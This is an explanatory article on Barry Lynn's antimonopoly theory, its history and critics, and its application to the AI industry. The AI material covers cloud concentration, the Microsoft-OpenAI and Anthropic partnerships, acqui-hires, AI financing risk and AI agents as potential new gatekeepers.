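# Barry Lynn on monopoly power and artificial intelligence

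## Lynn's career and his theory of monopoly

Barry C. Lynn is an American writer and former business journalist who directs the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank in Washington and Brussels. Antimonopoly is the view that concentrated private power threatens liberty and democracy as well as fair prices, and that the law should limit such power. Lynn argues that a few corporations, above all Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are using artificial intelligence to extend their existing power. The theory behind this argument predates the current AI boom, and Lynn developed it over two decades of writing about supply chains, supermarkets, chicken farms and bookselling.

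### From business reporting to the Open Markets Institute

Lynn worked as a reporter for the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, was a correspondent in Peru, Venezuela and the Caribbean, and then became executive editor of *Global Business*, a monthly for managers of multinational companies. In 2001 he joined New America, a Washington think tank, where he wrote *End of the Line* (2005), on the fragility of global supply chains, and came to direct its Open Markets programme.

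Google was one of New America's main funders. In June 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Lynn's team published a statement praising the decision. By the end of August Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, had dismissed Lynn and closed the programme. The New York Times reported that pressure from Google led to the dismissal. Lynn's team agreed, and told The Intercept that Slaughter's emails "clearly show the influence that Google wields over New America's operations". Slaughter denied that Google had lobbied for the expulsion, and said she had dismissed Lynn because he repeatedly refused to keep to the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality. Twenty-five current and former fellows signed a letter arguing that her handling of the affair had damaged New America's reputation. Lynn took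 his staff with him and founded the Open Markets Institute as an independent non-profit.

### What the consumer welfare standard displaced

For about four decades, American courts and agencies have judged mergers and other business conduct mainly by the consumer welfare standard, that is, by how the conduct affects consumers through price, output and quality. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued for the standard in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and the Reagan administration adopted it after 1981. Lynn regards this shift as a coup carried out through vocabulary. In *No Free Parking for Monopoly Players*, a short 2011 essay in The Nation, he listed the substitutions: efficiency replaced competition, the welfare of the consumer replaced the opportunity of the "citizen producer", and more stuff replaced more liberty.

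The citizen producer is central to Lynn's theory. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that early Americans saw themselves in the market as sellers of crops, goods or labour, and only secondarily as buyers. They thought that a person who depended on a master for a living could not speak freely in a town meeting, so political independence required either owning property or having a choice of people to sell to. On this view, monopsony, where sellers face a single dominant buyer, is as dangerous as monopoly. If a retailer forces its suppliers to accept lower prices and passes some of the saving on to shoppers, an enforcer who looks only at shelf prices will see a benefit, but Lynn sees harm because the suppliers now answer to the retailer.

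Most of his examples concern gatekeepers, companies that others must go through to reach customers, readers or essential services. The oldest remedy for their power is non-discrimination, the duty of an essential service to treat all its customers alike. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century*, Lynn (2021) described the aim as providing everyone with the same services at the same price, in the order they arrive. Structural separation is a heavier measure that requires a company to give up ownership of one business so that it cannot use that business to favour another. Lynn's version is that a firm which serves other firms "should not compete with its customers".

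### The history in *Cornered*

Lynn's second book, *Cornered* (2010), grew out of his 2006 Harper's Magazine article on Wal-Mart's power over its suppliers. In the book, Lynn argues that a handful of companies had come to control nearly every major American industry, often while selling under brands that appeared to compete, and that they were stifling innovation, lowering quality and making industrial and financial systems fragile. Lynn told Fitch that the book's main inspiration was Louis Brandeis, the lawyer who helped Woodrow Wilson design the antitrust laws of 1914 and later sat on the Supreme Court.

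Lynn bases much of his case on American history, which he describes as a contest over who governs markets. He begins with the Boston Tea Party, which he reads as a revolt against the East India Company's trade monopoly more than against a tax. Americans lost many of their markets to railway and industrial magnates after the Civil War and won them back in two stages, under Wilson and in the later New Deal. Lawmakers tried to spread ownership widely in farming, retail and light manufacturing. In heavy industry they accepted large companies but wanted at least three or four competing in each field, so in 1945 the government made Alcoa share its aluminium monopoly with Kaiser and Reynolds. Lynn (2012) gives figures for the results in *Killing the Competition*. The five largest beef packers' share of the American market fell from more than 70 percent in the 1920s to about 25 percent in 1975, and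 the four largest grocery chains' share fell from 27 percent in 1933 to 16 percent in 1982.

Those numbers show that concentration fell while the laws were in force, but not how much of the fall was due to the laws rather than to other changes in meat and groceries over half a century, such as refrigerated trucks and motorways. Some of the laws also hurt shoppers. The fair-trade laws of the 1930s, which Lynn counts among the successes, let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, which kept stores from offering discounts they were willing to give.

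In the same article, Lynn illustrates the loss of a market with his visit to Mike Weaver, a West Virginia farmer who raised chickens for a plant owned by the meat company JBS. The farmers owned the land and buildings and carried the debt, but JBS supplied the chicks and feed, weighed the birds out of the farmers' sight, and ranked the growers against one another. On one settlement sheet, the top-ranked farmer got 63 percent more per pound than the bottom one. Weaver spoke at two federal hearings on the industry in 2010. He said his birds had ranked near the top before then and near the bottom ever since, but he could not prove retaliation. Lynn regards this lack of proof as characteristic of such power, since only the company sees the scales. It also means that much of his evidence comes from people who cannot document their suspicions or who, like the two publishers he interviewed for the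 article, will not give their names.

### The power to treat each person differently

In *Liberty from All Masters* (2020), Lynn shifted his focus from the size of companies to what a gatekeeper may do to the individuals who depend on it. He divides the return of monopoly into two stages. The first began under Reagan, continued under Clinton, and produced giants such as Walmart, Citibank and ExxonMobil. In the second, Google, Facebook and Amazon rose much faster because they did not need thousands of stores, and they gained power over the earlier giants too. Lynn told ProMarket, the University of Chicago's publication on competition policy, in October 2020 that America had gone from 500 bosses to three.

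Railways once charged one farmer more than another for the same haul. Online platforms can go much further because they hold data on each buyer and seller, and can vary the price, terms, search ranking and news that each one sees. Lynn argues that sellers learn to keep quiet when an unexplained change in ranking can ruin them, and that readers who receive different news find it harder to argue from common facts. He also argues that prices stop carrying information between citizens, a point that critics have misread. The journalist Zachary Carter took him to believe that markets work beautifully once the monopolists are gone. In *Response to Carter's Review of Liberty From All Masters* (Lynn and Carter, 2021), Lynn replied that markets are political constructs and that his worry about prices is practical, because people who each pay a different price cannot see how a company treats the others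 and so cannot act together against it.

Breaking up a network does not prevent discrimination. Ten regional search engines might each be worse than one, and each could still discriminate. Lynn therefore ranks the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which regulated the railways, above the better-known Sherman Act of 1890, which let the government break companies apart. His Harper's cover story *The Big Tech Extortion Racket* (2020) opens with the East India Company, which lost its hold on American trade as soon as the British state stopped backing it. Railways and telegraphs posed a new problem, because nobody could dissolve them and keep their benefits. Lynn recounts how lawmakers applied the old common-law duties of ferries, stagecoaches and inns to the new networks, and he calls the 1887 Act "in many respects" the more important of the two laws. By 2024 he was calling it simply the "more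 fundamental" one.

He said so in *From King James to Google* (2024), an interview with Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, about another Harper's essay, *The Antitrust Revolution*. That essay goes back to James I of England, who in Lynn's account prided himself on being able to make and unmake his subjects by granting and withdrawing their licences. Parliament's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 took away the king's power to hand out trades at will, and Lynn traces the principle of non-discrimination to that fight. He argues that Google and Amazon now make and unmake people within their own domains. The comparison is good on arbitrariness, because a shop that vanishes from search results may get no reason and have no appeal. It is weaker on coercion, because James also had courts and prisons, and a merchant can leave Amazon, even if it loses sales by doing so.

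Applying railway law to the internet also raises a difficulty. Lynn states the rule as the same price and the same service for everyone, but Senator John Sherman, whom he quotes in support, spoke of equal terms "under like circumstances". That qualification matters for a search engine, which exists to rank some pages above others. Somebody has to decide which differences between two websites, or two borrowers, justify different treatment, and a flat ban on favouring anyone does not provide a way to decide.

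### Amazon and the book trade

Lynn told Hendrix that since 2009 he and his colleagues had based most of their analysis of the technology companies on one simple model, Amazon's sale of books. Books are physical, so anyone can picture a company controlling their movement, and they also carry ideas from author to reader.

Lynn cites estimates in *Killing the Competition* that the top four bookselling chains made little more than 10 percent of American sales in the mid-1970s. By 2012 Amazon alone had over 20 percent, and it put its own share of e-books in 2010 at 70 to 80 percent. According to The Nation's *Throwing the Book at Amazon's Monopoly Hold on Publishing*, the House Judiciary Committee found in 2020 that Amazon controlled more than half of the print market and more than 80 percent of the e-book market.

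The central episode began in January 2010, when Macmillan, one of the largest publishers, insisted on setting its own e-book prices. Amazon wanted to sell every e-book at $9.99 or less, losing money on many of them, and publishers feared readers would come to think of that as the natural price. Amazon responded by removing the buttons customers used to order Macmillan's books, including printed ones. It restored the buttons after more than a week and let publishers set their own e-book prices.

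Macmillan won the point in dispute, which complicates the account of Amazon as a company that dictates terms. But Lynn argues that Amazon had shown every publisher what it could do, and that Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had done almost nothing in response. When antitrust enforcers did investigate, they mostly went after the publishers for trying to control prices. Few cases separate the two theories so clearly. Amazon was good for readers if judged by price, but a theory concerned with dependence would focus on how it used its power to cut a large publisher off from the public over a commercial dispute.

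In 2015 Lynn's programme and a group of writers asked the Justice Department to act on Amazon. Their letter, published by the Open Markets Institute as *Open Markets, Authors United Letter to DoJ Regarding Amazon* (2015), conceded that Amazon had at first served both readers and authors well, but accused it of misusing its position as dominant seller to the public and dominant buyer from publishers. Fortune (2015) answered that authors had never been better off, and that by almost any objective measure Amazon had done writers and readers more good than harm. Douglas Preston, president of the Authors Guild, said in the Open Markets Institute's 2020 statement *Authors and Publishers Demand Action on Amazon* that authors' incomes had fallen by almost half in ten years, largely because of Amazon's demands on publishers. Preston's and Fortune's claims can both be true if many more people publish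 and each earns less.

Lynn made a larger claim in 2023, when he told PYMNTS that a single corporation's power was warping, in the aggregate, the kinds of books people read. This is much harder to test than claims about the Macmillan affair, because testing it requires some idea of what Americans would read if Amazon treated every title alike.

### From the think tank to the Biden administration

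Lynn's ideas became the core of the neo-Brandeisian movement, the present-day antimonopoly school in competition law. According to an American Bar Association article, the movement aims to attack concentrated economic power as such, on behalf of workers, farmers and small suppliers as well as consumers, and to oppose oligarchy in politics. Jonathan Kanter, then an antitrust lawyer in private practice, said in *Inside the new anti-trust battle against Google* (2017) that it was hard to think of anybody "more central to the discussion than Barry and Open Markets".

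Lina Khan took the movement furthest into government. She joined Lynn's programme at New America as a researcher in 2011, then left for Yale Law School. As a student there she published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017), whose title alludes to Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox*. "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" argued that the consumer welfare standard could not detect the dangers of a platform that prices low and spreads into neighbouring markets. Khan cited *Cornered* among the works on the subject in a later Yale Law Journal piece. She returned to Lynn's institute for a time, worked on the House investigation of the big platforms, and became chair of the FTC in June 2021. Kanter took over the Justice Department's antitrust division that autumn.

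In July 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on competition and blamed Bork by name for forty years of error. *The Antitrust Revolution* calls this the most radical change of economic philosophy since Brandeis and Wilson, and calls the three years that followed the greatest period of antimonopoly enforcement in American history. Khan's agency sued Amazon and Microsoft and pressed a case against Facebook; Kanter's division argued two cases against Google and brought one against Apple. Yet Lynn concedes, in a passage reproduced in First of the Month's *Barry Lynn's Anti-Monopoly Jeremiad*, that even if the government won every case, none was likely to achieve his main aim of making an essential service treat every individual the same way.

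Phenomenal World (2025) judged the record more harshly. It pointed out that the major monopolisation victory came against Google, which gives its product away, and that another win, meant to help the average worker, had protected the seven-figure royalties of authors like Stephen King. Kanter left office in December 2024 and Khan in January 2025. In ProMarket's *The Future of the Neo-Brandeisian Movement*, the antimonopoly campaigner Stacy Mitchell said the movement's momentum was in state legislatures and attorneys general's offices.

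### Objections to the general theory

The most widely read attack on Lynn was the journalist Jonathan Chait's *The Antitrust Theory of Everything*, published in The Atlantic in May 2026. Chait calls Lynn the movement's intellectual godfather but objects to the scope of his claims. In *Liberty from All Masters*, Lynn blames monopoly for "just about every ill in our society today", including inequality, the radical right, racism, homophobia and the collapse of the news media. Chait argues that someone who traces every problem to one cause will accept only one solution and will treat people who disagree as corrupt. Lynn told Chait that the only liberals who still opposed him were "those who are paid to do so". Chait also recalls that Lynn warned in 2006 of an economy freezing under Wal-Mart's control, and that the company then lost ground to Amazon and others without government action.

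Lynn's two stages can accommodate that last fact, since on his account a bigger boss displaced a smaller one. But a theory that counts the fall of one giant as further evidence of monopoly is hard to disprove. He has a better answer to the charge that he explains everything by one cause. He told ProMarket in 2020 that inequality also depends on how Washington regulates Wall Street and whom the Federal Reserve bails out, though he ranks those as second-level decisions, below the concentration of power. His claim that concentration comes first could be argued sector by sector, but he would need to do much more to establish it for racism or homophobia.

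The Open Markets Institute replied to Chait within days. In *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"*, it said that economists generally agree that government policy helps to shape markets, and that policy should protect liberty and democracy. Few critics would dispute the first point, which is much milder than Lynn's own statement, quoted by Chait, that "most prices are entirely arbitrary and political in nature". In June Lynn sent the magazine a letter, which it declined to print. The institute then published the letter as *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*, with an introduction in which it accused Chait of misrepresenting much of its work and leaving out facts essential to understanding it.

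The economics writer Noah Smith had supported stronger antitrust for years before he criticised the movement in Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*. His objections are mostly about evidence. Lynn told the Senate in 2021 that monopolists had pushed wages down by 20 percent or more in most industries and regions. Smith accepts that a lack of competing employers lowers pay, but he cites several research teams who found that concentration among employers has fallen in local labour markets in recent decades, even as it rose nationally. If so, a lack of competition may lower pay substantially without explaining why pay has grown slowly. Economists also disagree about whether markups, the gap between price and cost, have risen across the economy. Smith also thinks the movement picks poor targets. Grocers and health insurers have low profit margins, and after the Biden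 administration blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines, Spirit went out of business and 17,000 people lost their jobs.

Smith says a company that makes no profit does not control its market. This test works well against the claim that grocers caused inflation, but badly for Amazon's e-books, which the company sold at a loss to become the place where everyone had to sell. A gatekeeper can hold power over the businesses that depend on it for years before that power shows in its accounts. Smith says he worries more about corporate power than he did a decade ago, partly because of AI.

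In *Antitrust Populism*, Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) defends the standard that Lynn wants to overturn and disputes the history Lynn relies on. By his count, the Supreme Court has named low prices, high output and unrestrained quality or innovation as the goals of antitrust law more than 70 times, in every decade since 1911, so Bork did not invent them. The Court has also said repeatedly that size alone is not an offence. Part of Lynn's history still stands, because much of it concerns other laws, such as the Interstate Commerce Act, the Packers and Stockyards Act and the fair-trade statutes, while Hovenkamp is writing about the Court's reading of antitrust law. But Lynn's account of a two-century tradition that Reagan's officials overthrew in the early 1980s is too simple.

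Hovenkamp's economic argument is that large firms often have lower costs, so a policy against bigness means higher prices for consumers and, because firms produce less, fewer jobs for workers. He adds that advocates of curbing "corporate power", linking to *Cornered*, have said little about how to measure it. Lynn's Senate testimony does propose market-share limits on mergers, modelled on the Justice Department's 1968 guidelines, and a list of practices that dominant firms could presumptively not use. A judge could use those rules to decide when a company is too big to buy a rival, but not when it has too much influence over a government.

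Hovenkamp sees very little evidence that concentrated industries or large corporations have more political influence. He sees much stronger evidence of influence by trade associations, such as state associations of car dealers, which small firms often dominate. This should trouble anyone who expects a nation of small proprietors to be free of private power in politics. The law review article he links to, Hovenkamp (2026), also describes legal obstacles, including the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields lobbying from antitrust liability.

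In his testimony, Lynn says the most immediate threats, ahead of lobbying, are the silence of people who depend on a gatekeeper and the gatekeeper's control over the news and information that reach them. Studies of campaign money do not measure this silence, such as when a publisher is afraid to criticise Amazon.

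## How AI is said to strengthen Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Lynn applied his theory to AI in *AI in the Public Interest*, an Open Markets Institute report he wrote with his colleagues Max von Thun and Karina Montoya. They argued that a handful of companies, among which they named Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had already positioned themselves to control the technology's future by exploiting their existing monopolies and co-opting other firms. Most of the harms they listed were older than ChatGPT, including misinformation, the decline of journalism, poor pay for creative work, surveillance advertising and the abuse of small businesses. They expected AI to magnify these problems because the same companies would run it.

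The diagnosis therefore depends on who ends up controlling AI. If newcomers took that control from the three companies, people might still face gatekeepers, but Lynn and his co-authors would have been wrong about where the gatekeepers' power came from.

### Five sources of advantage

The following year, Lynn's colleagues von Thun and Hanley (2024) explained the mechanism in more detail in a report for the institute that the Mozilla Foundation supported. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* traces the large technology companies' advantage to computing power, data, capital, ecosystems and technical expertise.

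Training or running a large model takes a great deal of computing power, and few developers can afford their own data centres. Most use the cloud, which means renting computing power and storage from other companies' large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of that market in 2024, and CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts their share at 67 percent of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure between April and June 2026. Amazon's share fell by two points in a year and Google's rose by two. For the last quarter of 2025, TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts Amazon at 28 percent, Microsoft at 21 and Google at 14, using data from the same research firm as CRN.

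All three also make AI models or own parts of companies that do. A cloud owner can therefore give its own models the best machines, display them first, or sell them in a bundle with storage. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from many developers, and von Thun and Hanley see little to stop Amazon from favouring its own or those of Anthropic, in which it has invested. This is a warning about what Amazon could do, but they have firmer evidence about the cloud itself. Regulators in Britain, France and the Netherlands found large providers charging customers to move their data out, giving selective discounts, and using contracts and technical limits to keep customers from switching.

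The chip market is even more concentrated. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at 90 percent, a figure from late 2024. Developers also write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it costly to change supplier. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are Nvidia's customers, and they are designing their own chips partly to depend on it less. They benefit from its position only because they can outbid smaller customers when chips are scarce.

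Data gives large companies a less obvious advantage, since anyone can copy much of the public web. But the material still has to be cleaned, sorted and labeled, and big companies can pay for that work and for any lawsuits that follow. Microsoft has promised to take responsibility for copyright claims against customers over its AI products, which few start-ups could do. The companies also hold private data from search, social media and cloud services. Users' questions and corrections help to improve an AI product, and the improvements attract more users. This loop helps whichever company has the most users, though, and the most popular chatbot has been OpenAI's rather than Google's.

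Capital lets a company lose money for years while it waits for a market to develop. In 2024 Google had about $100 billion in cash, Amazon $89 billion and Microsoft $75 billion. Few start-ups can raise what a leading model costs, so they turn to these companies, which von Thun and Hanley argue attach far more conditions to their money than a venture capitalist would.

Ecosystems are the sets of connected products through which a company reaches its customers. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Office and Google put Gemini into its search engine, so both could offer AI to people who already used their products. Von Thun and Hanley regard control of these ecosystems as the main source of the companies' lasting power. The last advantage, expertise, follows from capital, because most of the few people who can build leading models already work for the largest companies or can be hired away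 by them.

### Circular financing and the risk of a bust

Some of the money that large cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them, because the developers use it to rent the investors' computers and the investors report the rent as revenue. Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Such revenue makes demand look stronger than it would if all the customers paid with money from other sources.

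Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the institute, warned about the finances of the AI boom in a 2026 report, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. In *The AI Bubble, Financial Risk* (2026), a Capitol Forum interview about the report, the interviewer lists hidden debt and "circular accounting shenanigans" among the signs of a bubble. Scherer focuses on debt and concentration, saying that eight technology companies make up a third or more of the S&P 500's value and that many data-centre loans fall due around 2029 and 2030. The chips in those data centres may be obsolete within two or three years, whereas the fibre-optic cable laid in the dot-com boom stayed useful for decades after its owners went bankrupt.

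Scherer also doubts that language models will ever automate much office work, because they make too many errors. That doubt looks weaker now that businesses use AI agents for such work, but his financial argument does not depend on it. Railways, for example, changed the American economy but still ruined many of their investors in the 1870s.

Scherer ties monopoly to what happens after a crash. A government can rescue an industry openly with loans, or covertly by letting a giant buy a struggling rival in a merger it would normally block. He says Washington did both for the airlines after 2001, and that passengers ended up with fewer choices and worse service. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, likewise warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust like that of the railways unless regulators act first. Blocking a merger can also do harm, as the collapse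 of Spirit Airlines showed.

### What changed hands in the partnerships

The institute's most contested claim concerns Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and has put in more than $13 billion in total, according to Quartz (2026). In return, OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its only cloud provider and gave Microsoft the right to build OpenAI's technology into Microsoft products. Outsiders disagreed about what Microsoft owned. Von Thun and Hanley cited reports of a stake close to 50 percent and a claim to 75 percent of profits, while others described a right to 20 percent of profits with no vote. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 settled the question by giving Microsoft a 27 percent stake.

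Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google were looser. The two companies had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by 2024, including $4 billion from Amazon. Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider, agreed to use Amazon's chips for future models, and gave Amazon's engineers and cloud customers preferential but not exclusive access to its models.

Von Thun and Hanley say that such arrangements "can be tantamount to de facto mergers", and the institute's 2025 filing makes the same point. They give several reasons. A company that depends on its partner for money and computers has little reason to compete hard against it, and an investor with billions at stake has little incentive to build a rival product. Microsoft, for instance, retired its own assistant, Cortana, after launching Copilot with OpenAI's technology. An exclusive cloud contract prevents other cloud companies from bidding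 for the start-up's business. A large investor can also influence a start-up's research and commercial plans without buying it.

Competition authorities investigated these deals but did not stop them. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, lists the inquiries up to December 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic in September 2024. It also closed its review of Google's investment in Anthropic, after finding that the deal was not a merger it could examine. The European Commission asked for information about Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2024 and was examining their renegotiated terms a year later. The US FTC ordered five companies to provide details of their partnerships in January 2024. A year later it said Microsoft's deal with OpenAI raised antitrust concerns, but it did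 not bring a case against the partnership.

These outcomes are evidence against the institute's phrase as a description of the law. They are weaker evidence about whether start-ups depend on their investors, because regulators reviewing a merger decide whether one company has gained enough control over another to count as its owner, and a start-up can depend on an investor with much less control than that.

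Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. In January 2025 OpenAI won the right to use other clouds, provided it offered Microsoft the business first, and that condition ended in October. In February 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in April Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them. Microsoft keeps its stake, a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and its position as primary cloud partner, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

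### Microsoft and Inflection

In an acqui-hire, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology, which gives it most of what it would get by buying the start-up. The start-up continues to exist in name. Inflection AI, which developed its own models and a chatbot, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million in a licensing deal. Other estimates put the total above $1 billion. Google made a similar deal that August with Character.AI, a chatbot developer, for an estimated $2.5 billion.

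The European Commission closed its inquiry into the Inflection deal in September 2024, and none of the other inquiries led to action. Germany's competition authority ruled that hiring a team in this way can count as a merger, but it could not pursue the case because the deal fell below the national turnover threshold. The institute's argument is strongest here, because a test based on sales will miss a start-up with talented staff and hardly any customers, which is the kind of company a dominant firm might want to remove before it grows.

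Inflection may not have had much of a future alone, however. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, suggests that start-ups like it could not raise the money that leading models require. Yet he also lists the deal among Microsoft's acquisitions, and calls it the only acquisition by a large technology company in his data that involved a developer of general models. The other acquisitions were of companies that make tools, applications and hardware, which mostly complement the buyer's products, so by his own account Inflection was an exception to the harmless pattern he finds elsewhere.

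### Barnett's case for the partnerships

Barnett thinks the partnerships are a sensible division of labour, because developers are good at inventing models and cloud companies can supply money and computers more cheaply than anyone else. Without Microsoft, he argues, OpenAI might still be "a relatively unknown startup", and Google would have faced one fewer serious competitor. He therefore thinks critics should compare the deals with other realistic ways of financing a new developer as quickly. If regulators obstruct partnerships, he warns, the cloud companies may build everything in-house and independent developers may never get started.

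He also attacks the theory of leverage, the idea that a company can use a monopoly in one market to win another. Suppose a company has a monopoly on shoemaking machines and forces its customers to buy its leather as well. Chicago school economists pointed out that it could already charge the most that shoemakers would pay for the machines. If it overcharges for leather, it has to charge less for the machines, so tying the two products brings no extra monopoly profit and probably has some other purpose, such as quality control.

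Barnett makes an important exception for companies that tie products together to keep out a rival that is at least as efficient and might threaten their main business. In the government's antitrust case around 2000, Microsoft had bundled a free browser with Windows and restricted how Netscape could distribute its own. Barnett argues that the AI deals do not work like this, because OpenAI could license its chatbot to Apple and rent computers from Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company. Microsoft also backed OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection, which he reads as hedging by a company that did not know who would win.

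He overstates OpenAI's freedom. His facts run to the end of 2025, and Microsoft kept its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models until April 2026. Bloomberg credits that exclusivity with raising Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the boom. Quartz reported that OpenAI's head of revenue told staff in April 2026 that the original terms had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. So the restrictions affected competition between cloud providers for several years, as von Thun and Hanley had predicted.

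On the other hand, the restrictions ended without an order from any authority. How much regulators contributed is unclear. OpenAI had become valuable enough to bargain, and Amazon was offering it a great deal of money, but Microsoft also made its first concessions while several governments were examining the deal. In July 2024, for example, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board. The threat of intervention may have helped to loosen the terms, although Barnett treats the looser terms as proof that intervention was unnecessary.

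The two sides also judge harm by different standards. Barnett wants evidence that a practice shuts out efficient competitors and so harms consumers. He considers the split of profits between developers and cloud companies "a business matter". For Lynn, that split is part of the problem, since a developer that must accept its supplier's terms is in much the same position as a publisher dealing with Amazon. In *AI and Market Concentration*, Von Thun, Radsch and Nie reject "wait and see" as a policy, arguing that companies become harder to dislodge once they are dominant. Barnett cites Nokia and BlackBerry as counterexamples, since both looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived.

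### The market in late 2026

The prediction that partners would not compete has not held up well. In 2025, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to businesses at a discount and taking customers from Microsoft, its largest investor. That December, ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American chatbot market, against 9.4 percent for Copilot and almost 6 percent for Gemini, according to figures Barnett quotes. Microsoft's ecosystem had put Copilot in front of an enormous number of Windows and Office users, but most people who wanted a chatbot still preferred another.

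OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with Google as leading AI companies. France's competition authority found in July 2026 that these three controlled more than 84 percent of the market for AI agents, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). The market is as concentrated as Lynn feared, but of the three, only Google was on his 2023 list. The Open Markets Institute's AI page, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, now names Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the corporations leading the change.

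Chinese models put further pressure on the leaders. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and adapt them. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use such models, which are cheap and easy to customise, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Barnett had predicted such pressure. He compares open models to Android, which Google let any phone maker use and which overtook Nokia's system within a few years.

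But a company that downloads a free model still needs computers to run it on. If it rents them from Microsoft, it no longer depends on OpenAI but continues to pay Microsoft. OpenAI has likewise reduced its dependence on Microsoft partly by turning to Amazon and Google. The institute's case is therefore much stronger for the cloud than for the models. Even in the cloud, newcomers are growing. TechInsights reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, and that the company entered the ten largest cloud providers.

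Google, Microsoft and Amazon also own stakes in the newer AI giants. If Anthropic takes customers from Gemini, Google loses sales but its shares in Anthropic become more valuable. Barnett takes this hedging as a sign of uncertainty, but it also protects the three companies, because they collect rent and investment gains even from developers who beat them.

### Prices, persuasion and agents

Cloud companies have already used their power to cut customers off. In its 2025 filing, the institute notes that Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 under pressure from Senator Joseph Lieberman, and suspended Parler, a right-wing social network, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Many people approved of one or both decisions, but the institute worries that a private company could make them alone, in a market where the banned customer had few alternatives.

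AI may also make it easier to discriminate between individual customers. A shop that knows only a customer's postcode can make a rough guess at what she will pay, but an AI assistant that has read her email may know that she has to fly on Friday for a funeral. Setting different prices for different people based on data collected about them is called surveillance pricing, and it extends the practice that Lynn objected to in railways and online platforms. In September 2026 the Open Markets Institute asked the FTC to use the full extent of the law against surveillance pricing (*OMI Urges FTC to Crack Down on Surveillance Pricing*).

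The Open Markets Institute's newest work concerns AI agents, which are assistants that can act for their users, for example by booking a table or buying groceries. The institute published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) in November, and George Colville set out the report's argument for Tech Policy Press in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. All the major AI companies have released agents for ordinary consumers since the middle of the year, and Colville (2026) says that each wants its agent to replace the dozens of apps and websites that people now use.

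A company in that position could charge merchants a commission on every sale, or recommend whoever paid it most. A shopper who tells an agent to buy running shoes may never learn what the alternatives were, whereas a search engine would at least show a page of results. Colville adds that people increasingly get political news from AI assistants, so the owner of a dominant agent could influence what they know about public affairs, and could threaten to withhold services they rely on.

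Colville describes what dominant companies could do but does not show that any agent has yet overcharged or manipulated its users. The institute says on its AI page that it still intends to study how advertising affects manipulation. Agents could even work against surveillance pricing. An agent loyal to its user could check fifty shops in a minute and refuse to reveal how urgently she needed the goods. It would be less likely to do so if the company that ran it also made its money from the shops.

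Colville thinks these dangers are much smaller where users can easily change agent, because a company that treats them badly will lose them. Von Thun and Hanley give an example that supports this view, writing that Facebook began to exploit its users' data aggressively only after it had beaten its main rival, MySpace. Google and Microsoft have an advantage in keeping users, which their chatbots' small market shares do not reflect. Colville counts 29 Google products connected to its assistant, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Android, and 18 for Microsoft's. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own a popular email service or a phone system, so their agents need access to other companies' products to do much of this work. Google and Microsoft could restrict that access or make it worse, and von Thun and Hanley warned in 2024 that dominant companies might treat AI rivals in this way.

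## Breakups, utility rules and the test of Google

*AI in the Public Interest*, the 2023 report Lynn wrote with von Thun and Montoya, proposed that governments take five immediate actions. They should ban gatekeepers from discriminating in essential services. They should separate the cloud from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. They should treat the data these platforms collect while providing essential services as public, and enforce copyright against the platforms. Finally, they should reverse the deals that gave the platforms influence over AI developers, and block similar ones. The report advised regulators to use existing laws first and to pass new ones only where necessary.

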